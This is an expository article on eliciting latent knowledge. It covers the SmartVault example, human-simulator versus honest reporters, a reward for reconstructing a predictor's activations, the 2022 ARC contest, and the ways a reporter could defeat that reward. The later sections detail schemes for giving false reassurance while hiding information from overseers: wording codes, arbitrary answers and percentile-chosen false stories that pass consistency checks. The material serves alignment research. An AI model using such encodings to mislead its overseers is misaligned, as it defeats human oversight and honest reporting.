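# Requiring reporters to compress or reconstruct a predictor's internal state

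## Predictors, reporters and honest answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows about the world, including facts that its questioners cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave it its usual form. It was written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep powerful AI systems in line with human intentions.

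An AI can know more than its overseers even when both receive the same data. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone that streams all its laser range readings to a human operator. The drone can infer the shape and distance of nearby objects from these readings, but the operator can't interpret them. The drone's knowledge is "latent" because it concerns things hidden from the person asking.

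### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain the problem through a story. A building called the SmartVault guards a diamond. It has a camera, and its machinery for stopping thieves is too complicated for the owners to operate, so they train an AI to do it. The core of that AI is a **predictor**, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People watch samples of predicted footage and judge whether the outcome looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage scores well.

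The weakness is that people judge only the footage. The search may find a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that lets a thief put a screen in front of the camera showing the room with the diamond still there. In both cases the footage would look perfect even though the diamond was gone. Extra cameras would make such plans harder for the search to find, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently elaborate plan might fool every camera at once, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to guard against plans their own security system finds.

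The missing fact seems to be somewhere inside the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond, and the picture comes from a screen, then its calculation presumably represents the screen. That calculation consists of **activations**, the numbers a neural network computes at its intermediate steps while processing an input. One activation might, for example, be high when the diamond is in the room and low when it is not. Real activations are rarely this easy to interpret. Neuronpedia, a website with tools for inspecting language models, describes them as huge arrays of numbers that are difficult to understand. The activations behind a given prediction make up the predictor's **latent state**.

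Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it means for a network to "know" a fact, so they rely on informal signs. One is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and that the predictions are good because of that feature.

The proposed remedy is a **reporter**, a second model that reads the latent state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can't label the hard cases reliably, so they train the reporter on easy ones. For example, a weak AI might run the vault and attempt only tampering so crude that any viewer would notice it. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will also answer honestly when the plans become too subtle for people to follow.

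### Two reporters with the same score

To see how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the human make inferences with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities, so that learning the value of one changes what to expect of the others. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net may have no such variable and instead have one for each point in space, recording what is there.

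A **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and reports the human description that fits. A **human simulator** extracts only the actions and the recorded and predicted footage from the latent state, then works out what a person who had seen them would believe.

In Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the write-up of a contest held in early 2022, a pair of scenes with identical footage brings out the difference. With the screen as the trick, the answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" are these:

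| What happens in the room | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a screen that shows it in place | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

The training data can include scenes in which the diamond is safe. It can also include clumsy thefts, where the footage shows the robber walking off and both reporters answer "no". The labeller cannot correctly label the theft behind the screen, because they see only what the camera shows. Every correctly labelled example therefore gives the two reporters the same score, and their answers differ only in the cases for which the owners wanted a reporter. A vault that relied on the human simulator would again reward plans that fool people.

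*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying strictness of oversight, still uses this distinction to describe the gap between what a language model represents and what a judge would infer. The paper cites evidence that the gap exists in practice, including findings that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct.

### When the human simulator is the cheaper solution

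When two reporters fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others, often simpler ones. Simplicity seems at first to favour honesty, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while a direct translator only has to look things up.

The human simulator can become shorter than the translator as the predictor grows. The simulator's size depends only on the human's model, while the translator's size depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones, and that distance has no obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells. Their imagined humans see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think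 in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or drift. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules by which objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is the shorter program once the objects are large enough.

Penalising slow reporters gives a less clear result than penalising complex ones. With a predictor of 10<sup>13</sup> variables, translating even one answer could mean consulting a large share of them, while the computation needed to simulate a person might stay fixed as the predictor grows. But the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. The simulator has to do the human's inference afresh from the footage, and some inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, take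 far too much computation to be practical. Christiano and colleagues thought penalising slowness was more promising than penalising complexity, and left open whether a clever choice of training questions could make honest reporting faster. They showed that the human simulator can need less computation, but didn't estimate how often it would.

### Why more labels do not separate them

The two reporters agree on every scene that the labeller understands, so adding a million more such scenes would not distinguish them. Systematic errors in the labels favour the human simulator, which reproduces them and so outscores the translator. Christiano and colleagues set label errors aside as the more tractable problem. They suggest, as one option, penalising only those answers that a person is confident are worse than an alternative.

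Labels from someone better informed help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a human operator devises the tampering and then labels the scene. The operator knows that the plan exploited, say, the ninth of a hundred software flaws, which an observer would probably never think to check. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong. However, a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts checks all hundred flaws and still answers correctly. It fails later, when an attack depends on something no human understands, such as the 2021 report's example of a fact about transistors that lets innocuous-looking operations corrupt a computer's memory. AI assistants could bring more attacks within human understanding, but the problem remains as long as the predictor understands more than people can learn on a comparable computing budget.

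Friedl and colleagues proved part of this argument. They define an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable. They call a system that gives the answers its evaluator would mark as correct an "evaluation simulator", which generalises the human simulator to any means of marking answers. They first show that if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. They also show that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that judges behaviour alone may still produce an evaluation simulator. For example, a model that learns to spot faulty code from perfectly labelled snippets might have learned to judge either whether the code is correct or whether an engineer would call it correct. The snippets can't show which, because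 the two judgements agree until the bugs become too subtle for the engineer.

The second theorem shows only what may happen, and both theorems assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so neither covers the mismatch of concepts that the Game of Life example depends on. The restriction to behaviour matters most for what follows, because it does not rule out methods that examine the system's internals. In Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the 2022 contest, the organisers already suspected that better data would not be enough and that the training objective would have to depend on the model's internal structure. One such objective rewards the reporter according to how well a second model can reconstruct the latent state from the reporter's answers.

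### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test proposals on paper, in a game between two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people answer questions. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may reply that the scenario is incoherent or that training would not find the bad reporter. If the reply fails, they reject the strategy, "regardless of how likely that is" to be how a real predictor works.

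The bad reporter must still give a plainly wrong answer to a question that the model has the concepts and information to answer correctly. Quickly exchanging the diamond for a fake counts as theft, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case that the breaker may not use. The breaker also may not use a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", since ordinary training techniques should weed that out.

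The scenario must also be internally consistent. *My research methodology*, Christiano's post about this way of working, describes a failure story in which an AI predicts the world by simulating its physics in fine detail. The story was inconsistent because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. A revised version, in which the AI mixes detailed and rough models, avoided this problem.

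Christiano grants the obvious objection that real neural networks do not reason in tidy Bayes nets, but he expects powerful networks to take many steps that resemble such reasoning, and doubts that a technique that fails on simple thinking would succeed on complicated thinking. A reader may reasonably not share this intuition. The case for the method rests more on the worry that a technique that works on today's systems might stop working soon after systems surpass people, with little warning and little time to find another. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

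By the time of the contest, the breaker had a standard hard world, and a new proposal had to cope with all nine features that the Alignment Research Center listed for it. These included a human whose model of the world is far simpler than the predictor's, translation that takes arbitrarily more computation than simulation, and tampering that no later action would reveal. The organisers also warned entrants to expect counterexamples in which the model does exactly what minimises its training loss. A strategy that loses this game might still work on every system anyone builds, since a counterexample shows that a failure is conceivable without showing how often it would happen.

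### Terms for measuring information

The proposals in this family depend on how much an answer reveals about the latent state, and a few standard terms make that precise.

An **autoencoder** is a pair of networks trained together, one turning an input into a code and the other recovering the input from the code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one whose input is an activation from a language model and whose code is a passage of text.

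Christiano and colleagues use a relative of this design, the variational autoencoder, as their worked example of a predictor. It first uses the earlier footage and the planned actions to predict a list of numbers, *z*, that represents what will happen. It then uses the later footage to revise *z*. Training penalises differences between the predicted and revised versions, as well as any failure to predict the later footage from *z*. The reporter takes *z* as input.

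**Entropy** measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone learns its value. For a quantity X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A question whose answer is "yes" 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so the listener usually learns very little from the answer.

**Mutual information** is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

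I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the camera always shows the diamond in place, and half the time the picture comes from a thief's screen. Where the diamond really is then has an entropy of 1 bit. The human simulator says "yes" every time, so its answers share 0 bits with the truth, and the direct translator's answers share the full 1 bit. A reporter that gave the false answer every time would also share 1 bit, because anyone aware of its habit could recover the truth by reversing what it said.

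## Rewarding answers that help another model reconstruct the predictor's state

The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while the direct translator's answers change with what actually happened. A reward could use this difference without new labels by favouring reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center considered two such rewards, one for answers that are hard to predict and one for answers that change when the latent state changes.

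Both versions fail, because answers can vary without being true. Suppose a person who watched a certain video would think it 70% likely that the diamond is safe, 20% likely that a thief has swapped it for a copy, and 10% likely that a screen hides the diamond's absence. A bad reporter can work out these odds as the human simulator would, then use the digits of the latent state's activations as a **random seed**, a number that determines an otherwise random draw. It draws one of the three stories at those odds and answers every question as if that story were true.

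These answers differ from scene to scene and respond to small changes in the latent state. They are consistent with one another because they all describe one story. They also fit the labels, because the draw has only one possible outcome in a scene where people are certain of the answer. They can even score higher than honest answers. If the diamond is safe in 99 of every 100 scenes that look like this one, honest answers to "Is the diamond there?" have an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and the drawn answers have about 0.88 bits. The draw adds very little to what a human simulator already does, so wherever the human simulator is simpler and faster than a direct translator, this reporter is too.

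### Rewarding a good reconstruction

The direct translator's answers seem to describe the predictor's state in a form that another model could easily use, which random stories do not. The main proposal therefore rewards usefulness instead of variety. It measures usefulness by training a second model, the **reconstructor**, to guess the activations from the answers. Training repeats these steps:

1. The predictor, whose own training has already finished, processes a scene and produces a latent state z.
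2. The reporter reads z and answers a set of questions about the scene. Call its answers a.
3. The reconstructor reads a, but not z, and guesses what z was.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make its guesses more accurate, and adjusts the reporter to give answers that lead to more accurate guesses.
5. Where people have labelled the right answer to a question, training also adjusts the reporter towards that label.

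The Alignment Research Center described the reward in words. Written as a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small, it could take this form:

Loss = −E[log r(y | x, z)] − λ E[log q(z | a)].

E stands for the average over training examples. In the first term, r(y | x, z) is the probability the reporter assigns to the labelled answer y when the question is x. In the second term, q(z | a) is the probability the reconstructor assigns to the true latent state after reading the answers. The weight λ sets how much reconstruction counts. When λ is zero, only the labels matter, and they can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator. When λ is very large, the reporter can gain by answering labelled questions wrongly whenever a wrong answer conveys more about z.

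Rewarding reconstruction by squared distance is a special case of rewarding log q(z | a). If the reconstructor outputs a single estimate and its errors are modeled as Gaussian noise with fixed variance, then raising log q(z | a) is the same as reducing the squared distance between the estimate and the true activations.

The reconstruction term needs no labels, so training can apply it to scenes in which nobody knows what happened. Training has to include such scenes because the two reporters give identical answers wherever people understand everything, and identical answers lead to identical reconstructions. The reporters' scores differ only if the training data contain some hidden tampering, although nobody has to know which scenes contain it.

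### Why the reward measures information

The reconstruction term is tied to mutual information by an inequality that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. Let Z be the latent state and A the reporter's answers, both of which vary from scene to scene. Let p(z | a) be the true probability of a latent state given the answers, as a perfect reasoner would calculate it. From the definition of mutual information,

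I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A) = H(Z) + E[log p(z | a)].

The reconstructor doesn't know p, and uses its own estimate q. On average, no estimate can give the true state a higher log probability than p does. The shortfall, E[log p(z | a)] − E[log q(z | a)], is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Replacing p with q can therefore only lower the right-hand side:

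I(Z; A) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z | a)].

The predictor is fixed, so H(Z) is a constant that the reporter cannot change. Any increase in E[log q(z | a)] then raises a lower bound on the information that the answers carry about the state. Training the reconstructor brings the bound closer to the true value, and training the reporter pushes the bound up. (Real activations are continuous, so integrals replace the sums in these definitions, but the inequality still holds.)

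The logarithm is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities it actually holds. Friedl and colleagues compare such rules with ELK and point out that a scoring rule needs the true outcome as an input. The true activations are available, so the rule can reward the reconstructor for stating its actual probabilities. It doesn't do the same for the reporter, because nobody has the true answers about the diamond to score it against.

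### One video, four situations

Suppose one video fits four hidden situations, which are equally common in the data, and the diamond is safe in only one of them. A person who watched the video would say the diamond is there.

| What has happened | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Honest reporter: "Is the diamond there?" | Honest reporter: "What has happened?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
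| A thief took it behind a screen | Yes | No | Theft behind a screen |
| A thief swapped it for a copy | Yes | No | A swap |
| A thief took it while the camera replayed old footage | Yes | No | Theft during a replay |
| **Information about the situation** | **0 bits** | **0.81 bits** | **2 bits** |

Before any answer, there are four equally likely possibilities, so the reconstructor's uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The human simulator's "yes" rules out none of them, so the uncertainty stays at 2 bits and the reconstructor's best guess is right one time in four.

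An honest answer is "yes" a quarter of the time, which leaves no uncertainty, and "no" three-quarters of the time, which leaves three equally likely possibilities, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, so the answer conveys 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits, and the best guess is now right half the time. Honest answers that identify the situation convey all 2 bits, so the guess is always right.

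The reward thus ranks these reporters in the order the vault's owners would want. It is also higher for honest detail than for a bare honest "no". But a reporter that always names the next situation down the table, returning to the top after the last, also conveys 2 bits, because the reconstructor can learn to shift each answer back by one. Passing information this way is a kind of steganography, and it is the main threat to the proposal.

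### Why the reconstructor has to be limited

A reporter that always gives the same answers to the same latent state has H(A | Z) = 0, so the information its answers carry about the state equals their entropy, H(A). With a perfect reconstructor, the new reward would therefore become equivalent to the reward for variety, and the random-seed reporter would again do well, because the reconstructor could extract all the information about the state from its made-up stories.

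The Alignment Research Center thought the proposal most plausible because a real reconstructor has limited computing power. If the reporter scrambles the activations and uses them as a seed to choose its story, recovering them might mean trying one possible state after another until one produces the same story. An honest statement that a thief is by the door narrows down the state in an orderly way that a modest model could learn. However, limited computation penalises only uses of the seed that are hard to undo, and training would steer the reporter towards ones that are easy to undo.

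A reconstructor with too much computing power could also recover the predictor's latent state without relying on the answers about the diamond. The predictor calculates that state from the earlier footage and the planned actions. If the calculation involves no randomness, a reconstructor that learned those inputs could repeat it and recover every activation. A human simulator that described the footage and actions accurately would then score as well as a direct translator, even if everything it said about the diamond was false.

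The limit can't be too tight either. The reconstructor must learn how the predictor represents thieves and screens to turn "a thief is behind the screen" into a set of activations, which amounts to direct translation in reverse. In the breaker's hard world, a single human concept can depend on a constant fraction of the predictor's variables, however many there are. A reconstructor too small to handle such a concept would gain little from honest answers. So the proposal needs a model strong enough to interpret honest answers but too weak to unscramble a random seed or rerun the predictor. The Alignment Research Center gave no argument that a suitable level of strength exists for every predictor.

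### Other tests of usefulness

In the proposals that the Alignment Research Center received, the second model's most common task was to guess the predictor's activations. In others, it predicted future observations or performed a task in the physical world, such as tampering with sensors or defending them, that would be easier if it knew where a thief was standing. The organisers grouped these variants together because they thought all of them faced the same difficulty.

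In the vault example, it still matters whether the other model has to predict the footage or the predictor's activations. Suppose a thief installs a screen that will show the diamond in place for as long as anyone watches. The false answer "the diamond is there" is enough for a model to predict the footage correctly, because the picture will look normal. A model that has to guess the activations does better if it is told about the screen, provided that the predictor represents it. Rewarding footage prediction therefore gives the reporter no reason to report the most thorough tampering, which no later observation reveals.

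Proposals also differed in how many questions the second model could ask the reporter. Some allowed only a few, while others set no limit, so that the model could build a complete picture of the scene in human terms. In the four-situation example, a single yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so the second model needs at least one more question to find out how the diamond disappeared.

In *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022) put the reporter inside the predictor. The first half of their network builds a representation of the scene. The second half predicts the rest of the video, and can learn about the scene only by asking the reporter questions in close to ordinary language. They train the whole system to reduce prediction errors, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the part that chooses the questions. A separate set of questions and answers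 from people keeps the reporter's language close to human usage.

They argue that a human simulator discards more of the network's understanding than a direct translator does. If some videos are predictable only with better than human understanding, a network that relies on a human simulator will predict them worse, so training should favour the translator. This compares only two reporters, and others may discard less than either. The argument also depends on videos in which the hidden facts eventually affect the picture. They also point out that the second half of the network might ask what the input was and repeat the computation. They suggest penalising long or high-entropy answers, as well as questions and answers that don't resemble human ones.

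Cunningham's *ELK Sub—Note-taking in internal rollouts* (2022) has an AI write notes to itself. While the AI simulates the results of a plan, it must periodically turn its internal state into text or another human medium, then turn the notes back into an internal state. Before the notes are turned back, another model rewrites them in a different form with the same meaning, so that only their meaning should survive. Cunningham would add a few "free bits", numbers that the AI may use as it likes, for what human language cannot express. The most important inexpressible features should end up there, and researchers could concentrate on interpreting those numbers instead of the whole network.

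Both designs could make the AI less capable, because it can use only the information that is kept when its state is converted into language. Krakovna and colleagues thought the loss might be small if a high-level summary was enough for good predictions. Cunningham worried that an AI might perform so much worse after reading its own notes that its behaviour with them would reveal little about its behaviour without them. The basic reconstruction reward avoids this problem because it leaves a finished predictor unchanged and trains only the models that read from it.

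### Why usefulness to a person is not enough

Rewarding the reporter for helping a person might seem safer than rewarding it for helping another AI. People would use the reporter's answers to try to predict the next part of the video, and the reporter's reward would depend on how well they predicted it.

This reward favours the human simulator. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and put up a screen that shows it still in place. A person who is told this may expect the picture to flicker or the thief to walk into view, and will be wrong if the screen is good enough. A person who is told that the diamond is safe will correctly expect to keep seeing it. More generally, a human simulator that already has the predicted video can describe whatever world would lead a person to expect exactly that video. The truth may involve mechanisms that people don't understand, in which case it would help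 them less.

Such a simulator needs extra computation to match the later footage as well as the earlier footage, but penalising that computation may not discourage it. The Alignment Research Center argued that the predictor may determine that tampering will succeed before it determines what is really happening. It would then compute what people will believe before it computes the truth, so the false answer could still take less computation.

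### The 2022 contest

Most of these proposals came from a contest that the Alignment Research Center announced in January 2022, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample already published, so that the breaker would need a new assumption about the world to defeat it. The organisers reserved the top prize for ideas that they had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

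They received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Proposals to reward variety received honourable mentions at most, because the random-seed counterexample was already on the published list.

Training a reporter to be useful to another AI was the largest winning category in Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, which covered entries from before 14 January. It had sixteen entries, compared with thirteen in all the other listed categories combined. The winners were Hoagy Cunningham, Gary Dunkerley, Gabor Fuisz, Curtis Huebner, Holden Karnofsky, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, James Lucassen, John Maxwell, Edmund Mills, James Payor, Mary Phuong, Andreas Robinson, Stefan Schouten, Carl Shulman, Simon Skade, and the team of Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar. Krasheninnikov received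 $10,000. Karnofsky would have received $15,000 for his proposals but was ineligible because he sat on the organisation's board.

Many people arrived at the same idea, which is some evidence that it is natural, but not that it works. The organisers had already considered most of the entrants' approaches, and were surprised by how much the proposals converged. A prize in this category meant that the organisers had to add a further pessimistic assumption to defeat the proposal.

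### The impossibility theorem and rewards that use the latent state

The theorem that Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026, which showed that even perfect feedback on behaviour may produce an evaluation simulator, has three conditions:

- The reward is 1 if the system's answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions, but would make some under other conditions.
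- The training method is "indifferent" among all systems that perform optimally in training. As far as the developers know, it might produce any of them.

The proof compares two reward functions. One rewards the answer most likely to be true given what the system can observe, and the other rewards the answer the evaluator would give. During training the evaluator is always right, so both functions favour the same answers. A system that maximises the second function under all conditions is therefore also optimal in training, and an indifferent method may produce it. That system will give a false answer in any case the evaluator gets wrong.

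The reconstruction reward doesn't meet the theorem's first condition, because it depends on the activations as well as on the evaluator's opinion. If the data include hidden tampering, a direct translator also scores higher than a plain human simulator, so training favors the translator. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't rule out the proposal.

Using the predictor's internals in the reward is a smaller advantage than it may seem. Friedl and colleagues represent a system by the answers it gives under each set of conditions, and they let the reward depend on anything the developers can observe. That includes a predictor's activations, which developers can record even if they can't interpret them. If the predictor is fixed and only the reporter is in training, the latent state is just one of the reporter's inputs, like the temperature readings in the paper's example of an AI that answers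 questions about weather reports. Although the reward uses the predictor's internals, it depends on the reporter only through its answers.

The theorem also follows from a more general lemma that applies to any reward of this kind. If a substantially different goal favours the same answers under all training conditions, a training method that is indifferent between the two goals may produce a system that pursues the other goal outside those conditions. The reconstruction reward can therefore guarantee honesty only if honest answers are the only way to reach the best score, or if something else about training is known to favour them.

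The contest organisers had left open the possibility that a reward based on behaviour could work. They thought the most plausible way was to make the loss too computationally hard to game, probably with an AI helping to compute it. Using a limited reconstructor is one attempt at this. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could instead get feedback from interpretability methods, which are meant to identify what a network's activations represent. Such a method could in principle be used to check an answer about the diamond against what the predictor represents about the diamond. The reconstruction reward measures only how far the answers, taken together, narrow down the activations.

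## How a reporter can encode the state without answering honestly

The reconstruction reward stays the same if a reporter and its reconstructor give the answers new meanings. Let f be any rule that exchanges answers for one another without merging two of them into one. A reconstructor that has learned the rule can undo it, so

I(Z; f(A)) = I(Z; A).

Labels determine what the answers mean in scenes that people understand. In other scenes, the two models can develop a **private code**, a convention that only they share. The reporter that always named the next situation down the table used such a code.

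Friedl and colleagues draw the general problem as a causal diagram. In their weather example, no arrow runs from the sunshine to the developers' feedback, because the developers do not observe the sunshine. With the reconstruction reward, there is a path from the unobserved event to the reward, through the predictor's activations. This gives the reporter an incentive to answer differently when there is a theft, but it does not determine which answer should go with which event.

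The same gap exists in the language models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained to describe activations. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that minimising the models' reconstruction loss does not require the descriptions to be legible, let alone accurate.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center described two ways to exploit this freedom. A reporter can hide information in its wording and in arbitrary answers, which the Center thought was possible in essentially any setting. If training blocks those channels, a reporter might still encode the state in a coherent but false story, but this works only under an extra assumption about computation.

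### Information in the wording

"Yes, the diamond is on the pedestal" and "The diamond is on the pedestal, yes" mean the same thing to a person, but a reconstructor can tell them apart. If an answer has 8 equivalent wordings, the reporter's choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The wording of 20 yes-or-no answers can therefore carry 60 bits, while their meaning can carry at most 20.

The code can be very simple. For each answer, the reporter takes one activation, finds which of eight numbered ranges it falls into, and uses the wording with the same number. The reconstructor needs only a table of eight entries per answer, or 160 in all, and no information about vaults. Limiting the reconstructor's computing power would therefore not prevent this code, and might even favour it over honest answers, which take more computation to interpret.

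Training could produce such a code without anyone planning it. Early on, the reporter might happen to use one wording slightly more often when a certain activation is high. The reconstructor would guess more accurately by learning this pattern, and the reporter would then get more reward by following it more strictly.

An honest reporter can choose its wording in the same way, so this channel alone does not favor false answers over true ones, but it does reduce the benefit of answering truthfully. In the example with four hidden situations, an honest "yes" or "no" about the diamond would add 0.81 bits to the 60. If the direct translator is a much larger or slower program than the human simulator, a small penalty on size or computation could outweigh that gain.

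### Arbitrary answers to questions people cannot check

False answers become more profitable when the reporter also encodes information in what it says. There are many questions to which the predictor knows the answer and a person does not, such as whether a draught has moved the dust behind the pedestal. Suppose there are five of these, the true answer to each is "yes" in 10% of scenes, and the answers are independent of one another and of what happened to the diamond. An honest answer to one of them carries

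−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and honest answers to all five carry about 2.3 bits.

A reporter could instead ignore the dust and say "yes" whenever some activation is above its median. It would then say "yes" half the time, which conveys a full bit. With five unrelated activations, it would convey 5 bits and could still tell the owners that the diamond is safe. The table lists these figures alongside those for the diamond question in the four-situation example.

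| What the reporter does | Diamond question (bits) | Five other questions (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything as a person would | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything honestly | 0.811 | 2.345 | 3.156 |
| Always says the diamond is safe, and uses the other answers as a code | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells the truth about the diamond, and uses the other answers as a code | 0.811 | 5 | 5.811 |
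| Uses every answer as a code | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A reporter that gives false reassurance about the diamond while using a code scores well above a completely honest one. If it uses the code but tells the truth about the diamond, it scores only 0.811 bits higher, which is small compared with the 200 bits of code that 200 uncheckable questions would carry. The highest-scoring reporter uses its answer about the diamond to store one more bit of code, so that answer has nothing to do with the diamond.

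The Alignment Research Center noted that a code can carry more information about the state than honest answers unless the true answers already have the highest possible entropy. For yes-or-no questions, this means each answer is as unpredictable as a separate fair coin toss. Few facts about a room are that unpredictable, and many are correlated, which further lowers the entropy of honest answers.

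If training scores reconstructions by squared distance, an honest answer might help more than its bit count suggests, because some bits reduce the error more than others. The presence of a thief, for example, might change thousands of activations at once. But a reporter that uses its answers as a code can encode whichever features of the state reduce the error most, whereas honest answers can convey only what the questions ask about.

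### Blocking the simple channels

The contest entrants proposed several remedies. One is to ask only questions with a few possible answers. If the reporter may say only "yes" or "no", it can't encode anything in its wording, and 20 answers can carry at most 20 bits instead of 80. But an honest reporter can then mention a thief behind the screen only if someone thinks to ask.

Cunningham's rewriting model, which he called a Synonymizer, would allow full sentences. Ideally it would take in text, images, video or audio and produce any of these with the same meaning. He suggested starting with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and prompting it to rewrite a paragraph with the same meaning but a different structure. But if the eight wordings of an answer still fall into two recognisable groups after rewriting, each answer leaks 1 bit, and 20 answers leak 20 bits. Even a perfect rewriter would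 not remove the code in the five arbitrary answers, because it has to preserve the difference between "yes" and "no".

Krakovna and colleagues proposed an entropy penalty, among other measures. A reader of their proposal doubted that steganography had any simple solution. Krakovna and colleagues replied that the penalty would discourage both varied wording and arbitrary answers, assuming that a code has higher entropy than the truth. They agreed that it would not solve the general problem.

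Such a penalty does little to favor honest answers when added to the basic reconstruction reward. With a perfect reconstructor, the bits conveyed equal the entropy of the answers, H(A). If the reward adds λ for each bit conveyed and subtracts μ for each bit of entropy, the total is (λ − μ)H(A). When λ is larger than μ, the 5-bit code scores higher than honest answers, which convey 2.3 bits. When μ is larger, the human simulator scores highest because it conveys 0 bits, so honest answers never score higher than both alternatives. The penalty has more effect with a weaker reconstructor, because it also applies to variation that the reconstructor cannot use, but a simple code contains almost no such variation.

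Consistency checks are a better remedy for arbitrary answers, because they stop the reporter from making up each answer separately. Suppose we ask the reporter whether anyone entered the room, whether anyone touched the pedestal, and whether the diamond left the pedestal. If each event requires the one before it, only four of the eight patterns of answers are consistent, so the three answers carry at most 2 bits. A chain of ten such questions allows 11 of 1,024 patterns, so the answers carry at most about 3.5 bits instead of 10.

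People can also compare answers across many scenes. If they know that draughts disturb the dust in about 10% of scenes, they can detect a reporter that says so in half of them. Matching the known rate reduces the information in each answer to an average of 0.47 bits, the same as in an honest answer. But a reporter can match that rate by saying "yes" in the 10% of scenes where some activation unrelated to draughts is highest.

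The Alignment Research Center thought that measures like these could greatly increase the computation that steganography requires. Each added check rules out more of the answer patterns the reporter could use, until the only ones left describe a world people would find believable.

### Encoding the state in a believable world

The random-seed reporter scrambled the latent state to sample its story, which made the state hard for a limited reconstructor to recover. The harder counterexample is a reporter that samples stories with the same probabilities but in a way that is easy to reverse.

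With the earlier odds of 70% for a safe diamond, 20% for a copy and 10% for a screen, the reporter could proceed as follows:

1. It works out these odds, as a human simulator would.
2. It takes one activation and finds what fraction of its usual values lie below the present one.
3. If the fraction is under 0.7, it picks the story in which the diamond is safe. From 0.7 to 0.9 it picks the copy, and above that the screen.
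4. It answers every question as if that story were true.

The reconstructor learns that "copy" means the activation lies between its 70th and 90th percentiles. The choice of story carries 1.16 bits about the activation. The answers agree with one another, and each story appears as often as people expect, so neither kind of consistency check detects a problem.

The reporter can encode more information in the details of its story. Suppose that both tampering stories leave six details open, such as when the thief came and what tools they used, and that each detail has four equally likely values. The six details can then carry 12 bits. Since the reporter tells a tampering story 30% of the time, the details add 3.6 bits on average, for a total of about 4.8 bits.

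If people check only that each story is possible, and not how often the reporter tells it, the reporter can send more information by using every story equally often. There are 8,193 stories (4,096 versions of each tampering story and one in which the diamond is safe), which gives 13 bits. Nearly all involve tampering, so this reporter would report a theft in almost every scene, whether or not one had happened. The Alignment Research Center made the more general point that a reporter can send information by varying whether it says tampering is occurring. Such a reporter may give a false alarm as easily as false reassurance.

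When people's odds match the true frequencies, honest answers to the same questions also carry about 4.8 bits. Information alone then doesn't favor either honesty or the code, so the outcome depends on which takes less computation and is easier to learn. When tampering is rarer than people think, honest answers carry less information and the code scores higher.

### The dark side of the moon

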